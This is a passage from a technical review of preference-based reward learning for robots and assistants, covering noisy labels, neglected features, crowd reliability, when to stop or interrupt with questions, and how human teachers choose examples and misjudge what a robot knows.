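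Nobody knows exactly how many labels are wrong in practice. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the share at 1.4%, 3.6%, 39% and 48% in four public datasets. The last figure would make the labels almost as unreliable as coin tosses, so the estimate may count disagreements between people as errors. The paper notes that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts, whereas many error-correction methods assume a constant error rate. The logistic model at least predicts more mistakes when two options are close.

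Errors may also change during a session. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a person's state during labelling systematically distort their choices, and whether the reward model learns the distortion. For instance, if someone teaching a robot became impatient and started to favour whichever trajectory finished first, the robot might conclude that they cared about speed.

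### Can the robot find out what the person overlooked?

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, May 2026) describes a way to detect from demonstrations which features a person has neglected. If someone consistently controls a feature, its value should vary little between demonstrations. If the arm always stays low but ends up at very different distances from the stack, the person probably wasn't paying much attention to the stacking.

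The normal amount of variation depends on the feature and the task. The robot therefore simulates demonstrators who attend to different sets of features, and records how much each feature varies when they attend to it and when they ignore it. It then works out which set of neglected features best explains the variation in the real demonstrations. A language model first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple when the arm is carrying coffee.

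Large variation in a feature may mean either that the person overlooked it or that they do not care about it. To find out which, the robot names the feature and asks for more demonstrations that take it into account.

Twelve people tested this with a real robot arm carrying a mug. They gave extra demonstrations after hearing which feature the robot was uncertain about, after watching the robot's current behaviour, or with no guidance. The normalised reward rose by 0.021 on average when people had heard about the uncertain feature. It fell by 0.016 when they had watched the robot and by 0.018 when they had no guidance.

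Most of this difference came from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. In the explanation condition, it assumed that people had concentrated on the named feature. When the researchers removed this assumption, the reward fell by 0.017. When they applied it in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanation was useful mainly because it justified this assumption.

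In the dish example, suppose that a person with weights θ3 notices only the height and answers A to the query {A, B} eight times out of ten. A robot that assumes full attention reaches a belief of 0.96 in θ1 and a belief-averaged regret of 0.57. If the robot had asked the person to focus on height, it could interpret the same answers as evidence about height alone. Its belief in θ1 would then be 0.41 and its regret 0.26. That regret is much lower than 0.57 but hardly lower than the 0.267 the robot started with, because the answers contain little information about how to balance height against stacking.

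### Questions about the neglected features

In their October 2026 paper, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues replace the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The robot starts with a belief learned from demonstrations and edits it in three ways:

1. It keeps what it learned about the features the person demonstrated well.
2. It discards what it learned about the neglected features and treats all values of their weights as equally plausible.
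3. It holds the weights of irrelevant features close to zero.

Information gain then leads the robot to ask mainly about the neglected features, and in some versions of the method the robot also tells the person to focus on them.

In the simulations, a robot arm carried either a utensil past a stove or a cup of coffee past a laptop. Each task had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones. Simulated people gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant features, then answered questions. The comparison method also used information gain, but started from the unedited belief.

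The edited belief raised the normalised reward by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, across 20 combinations of task and neglected features. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove task, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at that person. A robot that only suppressed the irrelevant features gained less. Much of the benefit therefore came from discarding misleading evidence about the neglected features. A robot that kept this evidence had to use its first questions to correct for it.

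The method depends on a correct diagnosis. When the robot wrongly classified a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it discarded good information and started with a lower reward. It made up the difference only after enough answers.

In the user study, 12 people taught a simulated arm to carry coffee under all four combinations of two conditions: whether the belief was edited, and whether explanations were included. They answered ten questions in each of two tasks, one where the robot knew too little about the laptop and one where it knew too little about the person. The edited belief and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, by similar amounts, and using both improved it more than their separate effects would suggest.

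Explanations made the questions easier and reduced participants' average workload from about 25 to about 17 on a scale from 0 to 100. The edited belief made no difference to workload. But participants did not feel significantly more able to tell the robot what it needed to know, and did not significantly prefer the versions with explanations.

The study supports the claim that directed questions help when the robot correctly identifies what is missing. It did not test the whole process, because the initial demonstrations came from a simulated person and the researchers gave the robot the correct diagnosis. Participants also knew all four goals from the start, which probably made it easier for them to judge a feature the robot named.

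The researchers also ran some of the learned trajectories on a real robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a stand-in for a cat. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, after ten questions the standard method still brought the knife noticeably closer to it than the new method did.

### Why can directed attention upset the balance?

In the simulations with one neglected feature, the learned reward eventually declined because people's answers covered only the feature the robot had named. The limit on the weights, whose squares cannot add up to more than 1, made this worse. The robot's estimate for a neglected feature starts at zero, and as it grows with more answers, the other weights eventually have to shrink. In the dish example, if the weight on height reached −0.9, the weight on stacking could be no stronger than −0.44. The robot would then choose A and miss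 the stack, with a regret of 0.6 for a person with weights θ3.

With two neglected features, this decline did not appear, and robots with and without explanations performed about equally well. Merker and colleagues suggest asking the person to consider more features as the robot becomes more certain. For example, the robot might first ask about height alone and later ask the person to weigh height against stacking. They have not yet tested when to make this change or whether new instructions partway through would confuse people.

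Real people may not follow the instructions as strictly as the simulated ones did. One participant in the user study liked balancing the features for themselves. If people keep weighing all the features, the robot will misread their answers as about the named feature alone. The instruction to focus would then create a new mismatch between the person and the choice model.

### Does it help to ask several people?

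Asking more than one person can also reduce the effect of mistakes. This works best if people want the same thing and make their mistakes independently. Ten people who watch the dishes from above will all miss the height, and their agreement will only make the robot more certain of θ2.

People also differ in how often they are right, so a majority vote can be misleading. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, weight each person's feedback by an estimate of their reliability. Their trainers judge single actions as right or wrong instead of comparing trajectories. If a trainer is correct with probability C, the verdict "right" multiplies the odds that the action is right by

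C / (1 − C),

and the verdict "wrong" divides them by the same number.

Suppose three trainers are correct 90%, 60% and 30% of the time. The best one calls an action wrong and the other two call it right. If the action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, its odds of being right are now (1/9) × 1.5 × 0.43 = 0.07, so there is a 93% chance it is wrong. The robot overrules the majority, partly because the third trainer is usually mistaken, which makes their approval evidence against the action.

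The robot doesn't know these reliabilities in advance, so Erskine and colleagues estimate them during learning by repeatedly updating beliefs about which actions are good and which trainers tend to recognise them. In a small game based on Pac-Man, a program that always assumed 80% reliability did poorly when the true figure was 60%, 40% or 20%. A program that estimated reliability did well in every case. When the true figure was 80%, the program with the fixed assumption did slightly better because it had nothing to estimate.

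The main experiments used four simulated trainers with reliabilities of 90%, 80%, 60% and 30%. The program asked for feedback on the actions it was most uncertain about. This helped most in tasks where few routes led to success and barely helped in a taxi game with many good routes. In a simulation of insulin dosing for an adult with type 1 diabetes, blood glucose stayed in the healthy range 61% of the time without feedback, 80% with feedback on random actions and 89% with feedback on uncertain ones.

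In all these tasks, the program also received the true reward from the environment, which gave it independent evidence about which trainers to trust. A robot that learns only from people's preferences would lack that evidence. All the trainers were simulated, and their mistakes were random.

A single reliability score also treats a person as equally reliable in every context, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out. But someone might judge stacking well and height badly, in which case the robot should ask them about stacking and ask somebody else about height.

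Earlier work let the learner choose whom to ask. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), the learner picks the teacher whose answer should bring its reward model closest to the truth. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) adds a cost for asking each teacher, so the learner must also decide whether another answer is worth that cost. Both papers assume that teachers share preferences and differ only in how reliably they answer.

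Even the best algorithm cannot fully compensate for people whose answers keep deviating from the true preferences. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) sets a limit on the total deviation of each source's answers. It proves an upper bound on the regret of its own algorithm and a lower bound for any algorithm, and both depend on the total deviation in the same way.

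Answers from a real crowd can also remove the advantage of actively choosing questions over asking random ones. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (September 2026) mainly used simulated people who always picked the trajectory with the higher reward. With comparisons from real crowd workers, none of the methods predicted preferences well, and none did better with actively chosen questions than with random ones. The methods treated all the answers as if they came from one person, so the result does not separate the effect of mistakes from that of disagreement between workers.

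## When should the robot stop asking?

Every question takes the person's time, and later questions tend to teach the robot less. In the dish example, the information gain of the best question falls from 0.32 bits to 0.16 once the person has answered B. Either the person or the robot can decide when to stop. The robot can do so by weighing the burden of a question on the person against the information it would provide, or against the improvement it would make to the robot's behaviour.

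### Stopping when a question costs more than it teaches

Bıyık and colleagues give each question a cost, which could reflect the time it takes to answer or how many similar questions the person has already seen. The robot looks for the question with the highest

information gain − cost,

and stops when this is negative for every question it could ask. With a constant cost of 0.1 bits, the robot in the dish example would ask about A and B and, if the person answered B, ask again. After a second answer of B, the best remaining question has a gain of 0.09 bits, so the robot would stop.

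The 2019 paper states that this rule is optimal. An obvious objection is that a question might not be worth its cost on its own but could still pay off as part of a series. The proof answers this with an argument from diminishing returns:

1. The information from a series of questions is the sum of what each one adds to those before it.
2. On average, a question adds no more after other questions than it would if the robot asked it now, because the answers partly overlap.
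3. If no question is worth its cost now, each question in the series therefore costs more than it adds on average, and so does the whole series.

Conversely, if some question is worth at least its cost, asking it does not make the expected total worse.

This argument works for a list of questions fixed in advance. But a robot can wait for an answer before deciding whether to continue, and a surprising answer can make the next question more informative. Suppose the robot is 90% sure of θ2 and gives θ1 the other 10%. Asking about A and B has a gain of 0.19 bits. If the person unexpectedly answers A, the robot's belief becomes almost evenly split, and the gain from asking again rises to 0.47 bits. With a penalty of 0.2 bits per question, the robot stops immediately under the rule. It would do better to ask once, and a second time only if the answer is A, for an average gain of 0.04 bits after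 subtracting the penalties. The loss is small here, but it shows that the rule is not strictly optimal.

To test the rule, Bıyık and colleagues needed to choose a cost. For each of 100 simulated users with known weights, they found the cost that would have made the robot stop once alignment had levelled off, meaning it stayed within a band of 0.02 for three questions in a row. They then averaged these costs and tested the average on 100 new simulated users. They did this for a constant cost and for one that favoured questions whose options differed mainly in one feature. In every environment, the robot stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest.

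This shows that the rule works as designed, but the test did not measure regret. The cost also came from simulated users' learning curves, not from anything people said about their time. To use the rule in a home robot, a designer would have to decide how many bits of information a minute of someone's attention is worth, which is hard to do sensibly.

### Asking only if the answer could change what the robot does

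The value of information avoids this problem by measuring a question's benefit in units of reward:

value = expected reward of the robot's best choice after the answer − expected reward of its best choice now.

This equals the drop in the robot's average regret. In the dish example, asking {A, B} first is worth 0.50 − 0.28 = 0.22, while asking {B, C} first is worth nothing because the robot would choose C after either answer.

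| Query | First question: bits | First question: value | After the answer B: bits | After the answer B: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| {A, C} | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| {B, C} | 0.06 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

A robot that values questions only by how many bits of information they provide can ask too many. If {B, C} were the only question available and the cost were 0.05 bits, the robot would ask it for no benefit. Adjusting the cost doesn't solve this, because the reward gained per bit varies between questions. It is about 0.7 units for the first question about A and B, about 0.4 for the second, and zero for {B, C}.

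Counting bits can also make the robot stop asking too soon. If the robot will put away the dishes every day for a year, the first answer is worth about 80 units of reward in total, and the person has to give it only once, but the information gain is still 0.32 bits.

Some recent robots use an even simpler test. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the robot asks whenever the entropy of its belief about the person's goal exceeds the cost of interrupting multiplied by the logarithm of the number of plausible goals. With the two candidates θ3 and θ4, the robot would ask at any cost setting below 1, because its uncertainty is as high as it can be with two candidates. But no answer could improve its behaviour, since both candidates lead to C.

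Counting bits does credit knowledge that could be useful in another kitchen. A robot misses this benefit if it calculates value only for its current kitchen. If a shelf blocked C in the next kitchen, an earlier answer to {B, C} would be worth 0.16 there.

The best direct comparison of the two approaches comes from language-model assistants. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that keeps several guesses about what a user means. It simulates the answers each kind of user might give to a question and estimates how much they would improve its response. It asks only if the improvement is worth the user's effort of reading and answering.

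On ambiguous factual questions, with the model GPT-5.4-mini, the value-based assistant's answers were about as accurate as those of a version that used information gain and another that asked until its uncertainty had fallen far enough, but those two asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. The value-based assistant also asked fewer questions when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, because it would often learn as much from a correction as from a question. A robot could likewise ask less when a mistake is easy to undo, such as putting a plate on the wrong shelf, but not when the plate might break.

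In a second test, the assistant planned cooking tasks for users with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. This result is weaker evidence about stopping rules, because the two systems differed in many other ways. In both tests, language models played the users.

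### How far ahead should the robot look?

The calculations so far assume that the robot asks one question and then acts. A robot that plans this way can stop asking too early. In the original kitchen, the question {B, C} is worth nothing if the robot asks it once but 0.07 if it asks it twice and the answers are independent. If the person picks B both times, the robot switches to B. If they pick C both times, it switches to A, because the people most likely to reject B are those who care only about height. The value of asking therefore doesn't always have diminishing returns, which the proof for the cost rule depends on.

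Looking many questions ahead takes too much computation, but the robot can calculate an upper limit on how much any series of questions could reduce its regret. This limit is its remaining expected regret, which is the regret of its best current choice averaged over everyone it still considers possible. In the dish example, the limit is 0.50 at the start, 0.22 after one answer of B and 0.09 after two.

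Suppose each question reduces the person's reward by 0.1 units. The first question is worth asking even if no others follow, because its value is 0.22. After two answers of B, the robot should stop, because even perfect knowledge would add less than the 0.1 lost by asking again. After one answer of B, the best single question is worth only 0.06, but perfect knowledge would be worth 0.22, so the robot would have to look more than one question ahead to decide.

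*APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) uses expected regret to decide when a robot that puts groceries in a fridge should stop asking questions. After seeing two demonstrations, a language model writes five preferences that would explain them, and the robot makes a plan for each. The reward is the share of items placed as the person wants, and the robot asks yes-or-no questions, chosen by information gain, until one plan has an expected regret of 0.07 or less. In 100 simulated cases, the robot found a suitable preference 58% of the time and asked an average of 2.15 questions. A language model that managed the whole conversation succeeded 39% of the time and asked more than three times as many questions.

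The robot still got 42% of cases wrong. Its stopping rule measures expected regret under its own belief, which can be low even when the person's actual preference isn't among the five candidates. Any rule the robot applies by itself has the same problem. In the dish example, a robot that has no feature for noise may correctly calculate that no question is worth asking, even though the noise from every plate bothers the person.

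### Is this the right moment to interrupt?

A robot can ask some of its questions during the task instead of asking them all beforehand, as in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023). The robot in that paper first practises on many versions of the task with different rewards. Then, at each step of the actual task, it considers pairs of actions it could ask about and estimates how much each answer would improve what it does next. It asks the best question only if the estimated improvement is above a threshold.

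The paper's example is a car in the leftmost lane, stuck behind a slower one. An impatient passenger would want to move right and overtake, while a cautious one would want to slow down. On an empty road, both would be happy to keep going, so the car has no reason to ask.

In a driving simulation, 22 people answered questions from this method and from two others, one that asked at random times and one that asked when the car was most uncertain.

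| Average result | Value of the answer | Uncertainty | Random times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Repeated questions | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| "Asked at the important decision points" (out of 7) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

The researchers tuned all three methods to ask about equally often in simulation, so the number of questions matters less than how much the robot learned from them. The value-based method learned more from a similar number. The uncertainty method, which asked when the robot was highly uncertain, mostly repeated the same question several steps in a row. Participants rated the value-based method significantly higher than random timing on every survey item, but significantly higher than the uncertainty method only on the timing of its questions.

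The method assumes people can answer instantly, which is doubtful in real traffic. Myers and colleagues suggest the robot could predict several steps ahead and ask earlier. Waiting can also make an answer useless. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested software agents on 84 task variants, supplying missing information at set points. Clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work, but clarifying an input remained useful until about halfway through. A robot should therefore ask where the plates go before it starts stacking them.

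To decide whether to interrupt, the robot also needs to know how likely it is to be right without help. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, work this out for a simulated arm that has just failed at a task and must either repair the problem or ask a person what went wrong. A correct repair costs 1 unit, a wrong one costs 11, and a question costs 3. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If p is the chance that the robot's own diagnosis is correct, then

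expected cost of acting = 11 − 10p,

expected cost of asking = 6 − 1.5p.

The robot should ask if p is below 0.59. This threshold rises to 0.82 if a question costs 1 and falls to 0.24 if it costs 6. At a cost of 10, the robot should never ask.

The researchers then let six small open models that process images and text decide whether to ask. None changed how often it asked when the penalty for asking changed. One asked every time, and when the penalty was 10, it lost between 4.6 and 6.3 units per failure compared with the best fixed policy. Another asked in fewer than 30% of cases, and lost up to 5.05 units when the penalty was only 1. The models' stated confidence did not indicate whether they were right, so the researchers recommend basing the decision on measured accuracy instead. Larger models may do better, and a script supplied the answers, but the experiment shows that telling a model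 the penalty doesn't guarantee that it will take it into account.

Whether a question is worth asking also depends on what else the person is doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several software agents that share one person's attention. An agent with other work to do can benefit from asking sooner, because the person may answer while it works. But its question may delay another agent that cannot continue without help. The paper shows that scoring each agent's question separately can't give the best order. Its method of scheduling questions jointly cut total costs by 18% to 31% compared with three common rules. A household with several robots would face the same problem.

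### What happens when the person decides?

The person knows what they want and how tired they are of answering, but they can't see the robot's belief. In their second in-person study, Habibian and colleagues tested how well people judge when a robot is ready. Ten participants taught a Fetch robot arm to stack dishes. After each question, up to a limit of twelve, they could stop teaching and put the robot to work. Each participant did this once with information-gain questions and once with the combined rule, in varying order.

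The researchers counted the robot as ready when its regret first fell below 0.2, usually after two to four questions. Participants put it to work after about six questions with the combined rule, but with information gain alone they never felt confident enough to do so and answered all twelve.

Participants answered about two to four unnecessary questions with the combined rule and eight to ten with information gain. They probably kept teaching because of understanding error, since information-gain questions hid the robot's progress from them. These counts probably understate the waste, because some participants might have continued past the limit of twelve questions.

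Understanding error can also lead to the opposite mistake, in which the person stops the questions too soon. Suppose the person in the dish example has answered B once, and the robot then asks about B and C. Both options stack the dishes fairly well, so the person might conclude that the robot has understood the task and put it to work. It would then choose B and carry the dishes too high. This would usually be the worse mistake, since an unnecessary question wastes a minute but dropping a stack of plates destroys them. Participants in the study generally avoided it, but the robot had little to learn and learned it quickly. On a harder task, people might trust a robot whose questions made it seem to have learned the task before it had.

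The study is small, and the point at which it counts the robot as "ready" is approximate. Participants had their own preferences, so the study presumably calculated regret from an estimate of what each person wanted. Regret can also rise again after falling below the threshold. And, as in the dish example, low belief-averaged regret doesn't ensure that the robot chooses the right trajectory.

An automatic rule would also have worked poorly for the participant who kept changing their preferences. It might have stopped the questions just before the person changed their mind, whereas someone who decides when to stop can at least keep teaching.

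The study also did not test the simpler remedy of playing back the learned trajectory after every few answers and asking whether it is good enough. Each check would take about half as long as a question with two options, and people would judge the robot's behaviour directly instead of inferring it from the questions.

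## Does a person's wrong idea of the robot slow its learning?

When the robot picks the questions, a person can completely misunderstand it and still teach it well, because their answers depend on what they want rather than what they think it knows. The misunderstanding does harm only if it affects when the person stops answering or leads them to answer strategically, for instance by always picking the better-stacked option to emphasize stacking.

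When the person picks the examples, they have to guess what the robot still needs to see. Mirenzi and Admoni study teaching in which the person builds two behaviours and marks one as better. The robot then updates its belief as if it had asked about that pair and received that answer. A person who knows the goal can teach faster this way than by answering questions, but only if they have a fairly accurate idea of what the robot already knows.

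### Why does a question gain at most one bit on average?

Suppose that people never make mistakes, so an answer removes every candidate that disagrees with it. If a share m of the robot's belief is left, the answer has provided −log₂(m) bits, which is one bit when half is left and two when a quarter is left.

The robot doesn't know which answer it will get. By its own reckoning, it will keep the share m with probability m, and the other share, 1 − m, with probability 1 − m. Therefore

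expected bits = −m × log₂(m) − (1 − m) × log₂(1 − m).

The average gain is largest when m is one half, where it equals exactly 1 bit. A lopsided question, which keeps a quarter of the belief after one answer and three quarters after the other, gains 2 bits a quarter of the time and 0.42 bits the rest of the time, for an average of 0.81 bits.

The limit applies to every rule that chooses two-option questions without knowing the true weights, including volume removal and information gain. Mistaken answers reduce the gain further. In the dish example, the best first question would yield 0.92 bits if people never made mistakes, but it yields only 0.32 bits under the logistic model.

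A teacher who knows the goal can choose a lopsided pair for which the unlikely answer is correct. For example, if comparisons are error-free, a person with weights θ1 can show the robot that A is better than B. People with weights θ2 or θ3 would disagree, so this one comparison leaves only θ1 and provides 1.58 bits. A person with weights θ2 can do the same by showing that B is better than C.

The person with weights θ3 needs two pairs, because θ3 lies between the other candidates (it equals 0.6 × θ1 + 0.8 × θ2). Whenever people with weights θ1 and θ2 agree about a pair, this person agrees with them, so no single pair can rule out both. Showing that C is better than A rules out θ1, and showing that C is better than B rules out θ2. Averaged over the three possible people, the best first pair provides 1.25 bits of information.

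The advantage can be much larger. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes a learner that has to find a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. The threshold could be the greatest height, in metres, at which a person will let the robot carry a plate. A robot that halves the range with each question needs about 10 questions. A teacher needs only two examples for any level of precision, one height that is just acceptable and one that is just too high.

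### Two bits from one pair

Mirenzi and Admoni illustrate the teacher's advantage with a two-feature example. Weights of length 1 are directions on a circle, and an error-free comparison limits them to one half of it. If the robot knows nothing yet, any first comparison rules out exactly half of the possible directions, so it gives one bit of information no matter who chooses the pair.

Now suppose that the robot's belief is spread evenly over the remaining 180 degrees, and that the true direction is just under 45 degrees from one end. The robot's best question cuts the range in half and leaves 90 degrees. The teacher can put the cut right beside the true direction and keep only the 45 degrees that contain it. This removes three quarters of the possibilities, which is worth two bits. (Mirenzi and Admoni give the fractions and the bits, and these angles match them.)

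Removing more possibilities doesn't always bring the robot closer to the truth. If a pair provides b bits, then

gain in average alignment = (2^b − 1) × (average alignment before − average alignment of the removed candidates).

For the person with weights θ3, the two useful pairs each provide 0.58 bits. Showing that C is better than A removes θ1, the candidate furthest from the truth, and raises the average alignment from 0.80 to 0.90. Showing that C is better than B removes θ2, whose alignment is 0.80, so the average stays the same. The belief-averaged regret rises from 0.267 to 0.3, because half of the robot's belief is now in θ1. The simulated teachers in the study choose pairs by the share of belief they remove, so they would rate these two equally.

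### How does the teacher's idea of the robot go out of date?

Drift, the gap between the robot's belief and the teacher's model of it, can arise when several people teach the same robot. In an example from Mirenzi and Admoni, one family member teaches a robot on Monday where the utensils go, and another corrects the mug's position on Thursday. The first person then returns and wastes time teaching the mug's position again.

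Mirenzi and Admoni show that, with error-free comparisons, drift in bits changes by an exact amount with each event:

- A pair that the teacher did not see adds the number of bits it provided to the robot.
- A true statement by the robot about its belief subtracts the number of bits it removes from the teacher's model.
- The teacher's own pair adds the bits it really provides and subtracts the bits the teacher expected it to provide.

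A wasted pair therefore brings the teacher's model up to date, but it uses up a turn. A statement can make the same repair without using one. Drift also limits how much a pair can fall short of the teacher's expectations:

bits provided ≥ bits the teacher expects − drift.

Suppose a second teacher in the circle example did not see the first teacher's pair. They think the robot is still considering 180 degrees when only 45 are left, so the drift is log₂(180 / 45) = 2 bits. The pair that looks best to them is the one the first teacher already showed. They would expect it to give the robot 2 bits, but it would give none.

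### Which statement corrects the most?

The robot makes a statement in the same form as the teacher's examples, by showing two behaviours and marking the one it rates as better. The statement doesn't also have to gather information, as a revealing query does. Mirenzi and Admoni compare two ways of choosing the statement.

An average-belief statement summarises what the robot believes, whoever is listening. The robot tells the teacher that the true direction is within 90 degrees of the robot's average. To make a corrective statement, the robot keeps an estimate of what the teacher thinks. Among the statements that fit its whole belief, it picks the one that rules out the largest part of the teacher's model.

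| Situation | Range left in the robot's belief | Range left in the second teacher's model | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first teacher's pair | 45° | 180° | 2 bits |
| After an average-belief statement | 45° | 112.5° | 1.32 bits |
| After a corrective statement | 45° | 45° | 0 |

The average-belief statement yields only 0.68 bits of information. The second teacher would still choose the pair the robot has already seen, so the robot would learn nothing from that turn. After the corrective statement, the teacher can put the next cut on the other side of the true direction, which leaves the robot with almost no uncertainty.

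### How much did drift cost simulated teachers?

Mirenzi and Admoni simulated a robot with 10 to 30 features. Four teachers took turns of two rounds each, and the robot made one statement at the start of each turn. Each teacher's model of the robot included only the pairs that teacher had shown and any statements from the robot. For comparison, they also simulated teachers who always knew the robot's exact belief, and a robot that chose its own questions by volume removal. They ran 50 trials of each and counted the rounds needed to reach an average alignment of 0.8.

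| Who chose the pairs | Rounds per feature | Rounds with 30 features |
|---|---|---|
| The robot | 1.6 | 48 |
| Teachers who always knew its belief | 0.8 | 24 |
| Teachers who received no statements | 1.1 | 33 |
| Teachers who received corrective statements | 0.95 | 29 |

Even when the teacher's idea of it was outdated, the robot needed about a third fewer rounds than when it asked its own questions. Drift added 0.3 rounds per feature, and corrective statements removed about half of that. Average-belief statements helped with 10 features but not with 20 or more. They rule out only directions more than 90 degrees from the robot's average, and few of those remain once the teacher has narrowed down the possibilities.

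The number of rounds grew in proportion to the number of features, whoever chose the pairs. Mirenzi and Admoni prove that the bits required grow at least this fast, because the share of all directions that are close to the true one shrinks rapidly as features are added. Their bound is loose, though, since with 30 features it gives a minimum of only about 7 bits for an alignment of 0.8, while the robot needed 48 rounds.

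These results come from very capable teachers. They calculated which pair would remove the most from their model of the robot, and they could use any comparison, even one that no two real behaviours would produce. The robot also estimated exactly what each teacher thought, which it might not do with real people.

### Did corrective statements help real people?

In the 101-person study, participants taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Each object had three features: its sideways position, its front-to-back position, and the negative of its squared distance from the plate. The third feature lets the reward peak at a particular spot.

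Each participant taught in blocks of 16 rounds, taking turns with a simulated co-teacher who always knew the robot's exact belief. A screen hid the co-teacher's pairs, so participants knew the robot had learned something but not what. The robot made no statements in one block and either average-belief or corrective statements in the other two. The instructions were the same for both kinds of statement.

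| Advantage of corrective statements, in standard deviations | Final alignment | Drop in regret during the participant's own rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Over no statements | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Over average-belief statements | 0.24 | 0.07 |

These effects are all small, and all but the last were statistically significant. They are measured in standard deviations of the difference between one person's results in two blocks. If those differences follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.30 means that about 62% of people would do better with corrective statements than with none. An effect of 0.07 means that only about 53% would do better with corrective statements than with average-belief statements.

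So telling a returning teacher what the robot has learned seems worthwhile. The evidence for tailoring the message to that teacher is weaker because it comes from final alignment, which also depends on the co-teacher's half of the rounds.

The study does not show that people teach better by choosing examples than by answering questions. Participants completed two further blocks in which the robot asked questions, but Mirenzi and Admoni did not analyse them, so the only evidence that human teachers have an advantage over questions comes from simulation. The task was also easy, since participants only had to drag a cup across a screen. Building two complete motions for a many-jointed arm is much harder, and that difficulty led roboticists to use comparisons in the first place.

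### Do people choose good examples?

Real teachers may not match the simulated ones. In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz asked people to teach a robot a concept without telling them how, and found that their teaching fell short of the best possible strategy in several ways. People taught much faster in a second experiment, which tried to get them to use that strategy. In *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) again found that people often do not come up with the best sequence of examples by themselves.

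Zhu and colleagues point out that the robot could help with this. Even before it has learned the person's threshold, it could explain how to teach one well. For example, it could say that someone who wanted to teach 0.3 should show one example at 0.29 and another at 0.31.

Good examples can still fail if the teacher is wrong about what the learner considers possible. *When teaching breaks down* (Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues, 2018) studied this with people teaching people. Twenty teachers learned that a machine switched on only when two particular blocks were on top of it, then chose examples for someone who had never seen it. On average, they gave 8.2 examples and rated their confidence at 6.05 out of 7. Only half of the 200 learners could then predict the machine's behaviour with at most one mistake.

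To find out why, the researchers gave the examples to a computer model of a learner. When the model was limited to 30 simple rules, the examples from 15 of the 20 teachers were enough to identify the right one. With 120 rules, including more complicated combinations of blocks, the examples from only five teachers were enough. Some human learners had considered even stranger rules, such as that the blocks had to spell an English word. In a second experiment, new learners did better with the same examples after seeing how similar machines worked.

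A robot's teacher could make the same mistake. Suppose the person with weights θ3 assumes any robot knows not to miss the stack, and so never considers that it might believe θ1. The person shows that C is better than B and thinks the lesson is over. But the robot still considers θ1 as likely as θ3, and its belief-averaged regret is 0.3, higher than before the lesson.

Mirenzi and Admoni's corrective statements could not fix this, because the statements only remove possibilities from the teacher's model, and this teacher needs to add one. The calculation of drift in bits also fails, because it assumes that the teacher's model still includes everything the robot considers possible. Mirenzi and Admoni acknowledge that their method would need extending to cover teachers with biased beliefs.

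### Can the robot correct a biased teacher?

*Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2025) proposed the kind of statement that Mirenzi and Admoni later adapted. In it, a robot learns a rule for sorting cards and comments after each card on what it has learned. Like questions, comments can mislead the teacher if they are chosen only to gain information, and the teacher may then go back over things the robot already knows. The paper proposed that the robot estimate what the teacher thinks the robot knows, and begin each comment with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if".

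Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, built a version of this robot and tested it. Each card has a colour, a fill, a number and a shape, and the rule depends on only one of these. For example, red cards go in the first bin, blue cards in the second, and green cards in either. The robot watches for two biases:

- With the representativeness heuristic, the teacher keeps placing cards that resemble the rule, such as red and blue ones, and neglects the cards that would rule out shape, fill or number.
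- With confirmation bias, the teacher expects the robot to talk about the rule they are teaching, and may misread a comment about something else.

The robot maintains several models of the teacher, with and without these biases, and shifts its belief towards those that best predict the cards the teacher plays. If it detects a likely misunderstanding, it acknowledges what the teacher seems to be teaching, such as that the rule is about shape, and then names an alternative that is still possible, such as fill. This restores the alternative to the teacher's model.

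Thirty people each taught this robot and two others that did not model the teacher's beliefs. All three sometimes made two statements, so that this robot would not do better merely by saying more. One comparison robot made two statements whenever this robot's method would have, and the other did so at random times.

People's next cards were significantly more informative after two statements from the new robot than after two from either of the others. People also rated its comments more useful (3.62, against 3.14 for each of the others). But they were not significantly more confident that they understood what it had learned, and did not finish significantly sooner.

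The new robot also did not clearly reduce the number of cards people placed after it had learned the rule, even though people earned a bonus for stopping on time. This result is the closest to understanding error, and it suggests that people can choose better examples without getting better at judging when the robot has learned. The task was simple, and many participants could not tell the three robots apart, so a harder task might show a larger effect.

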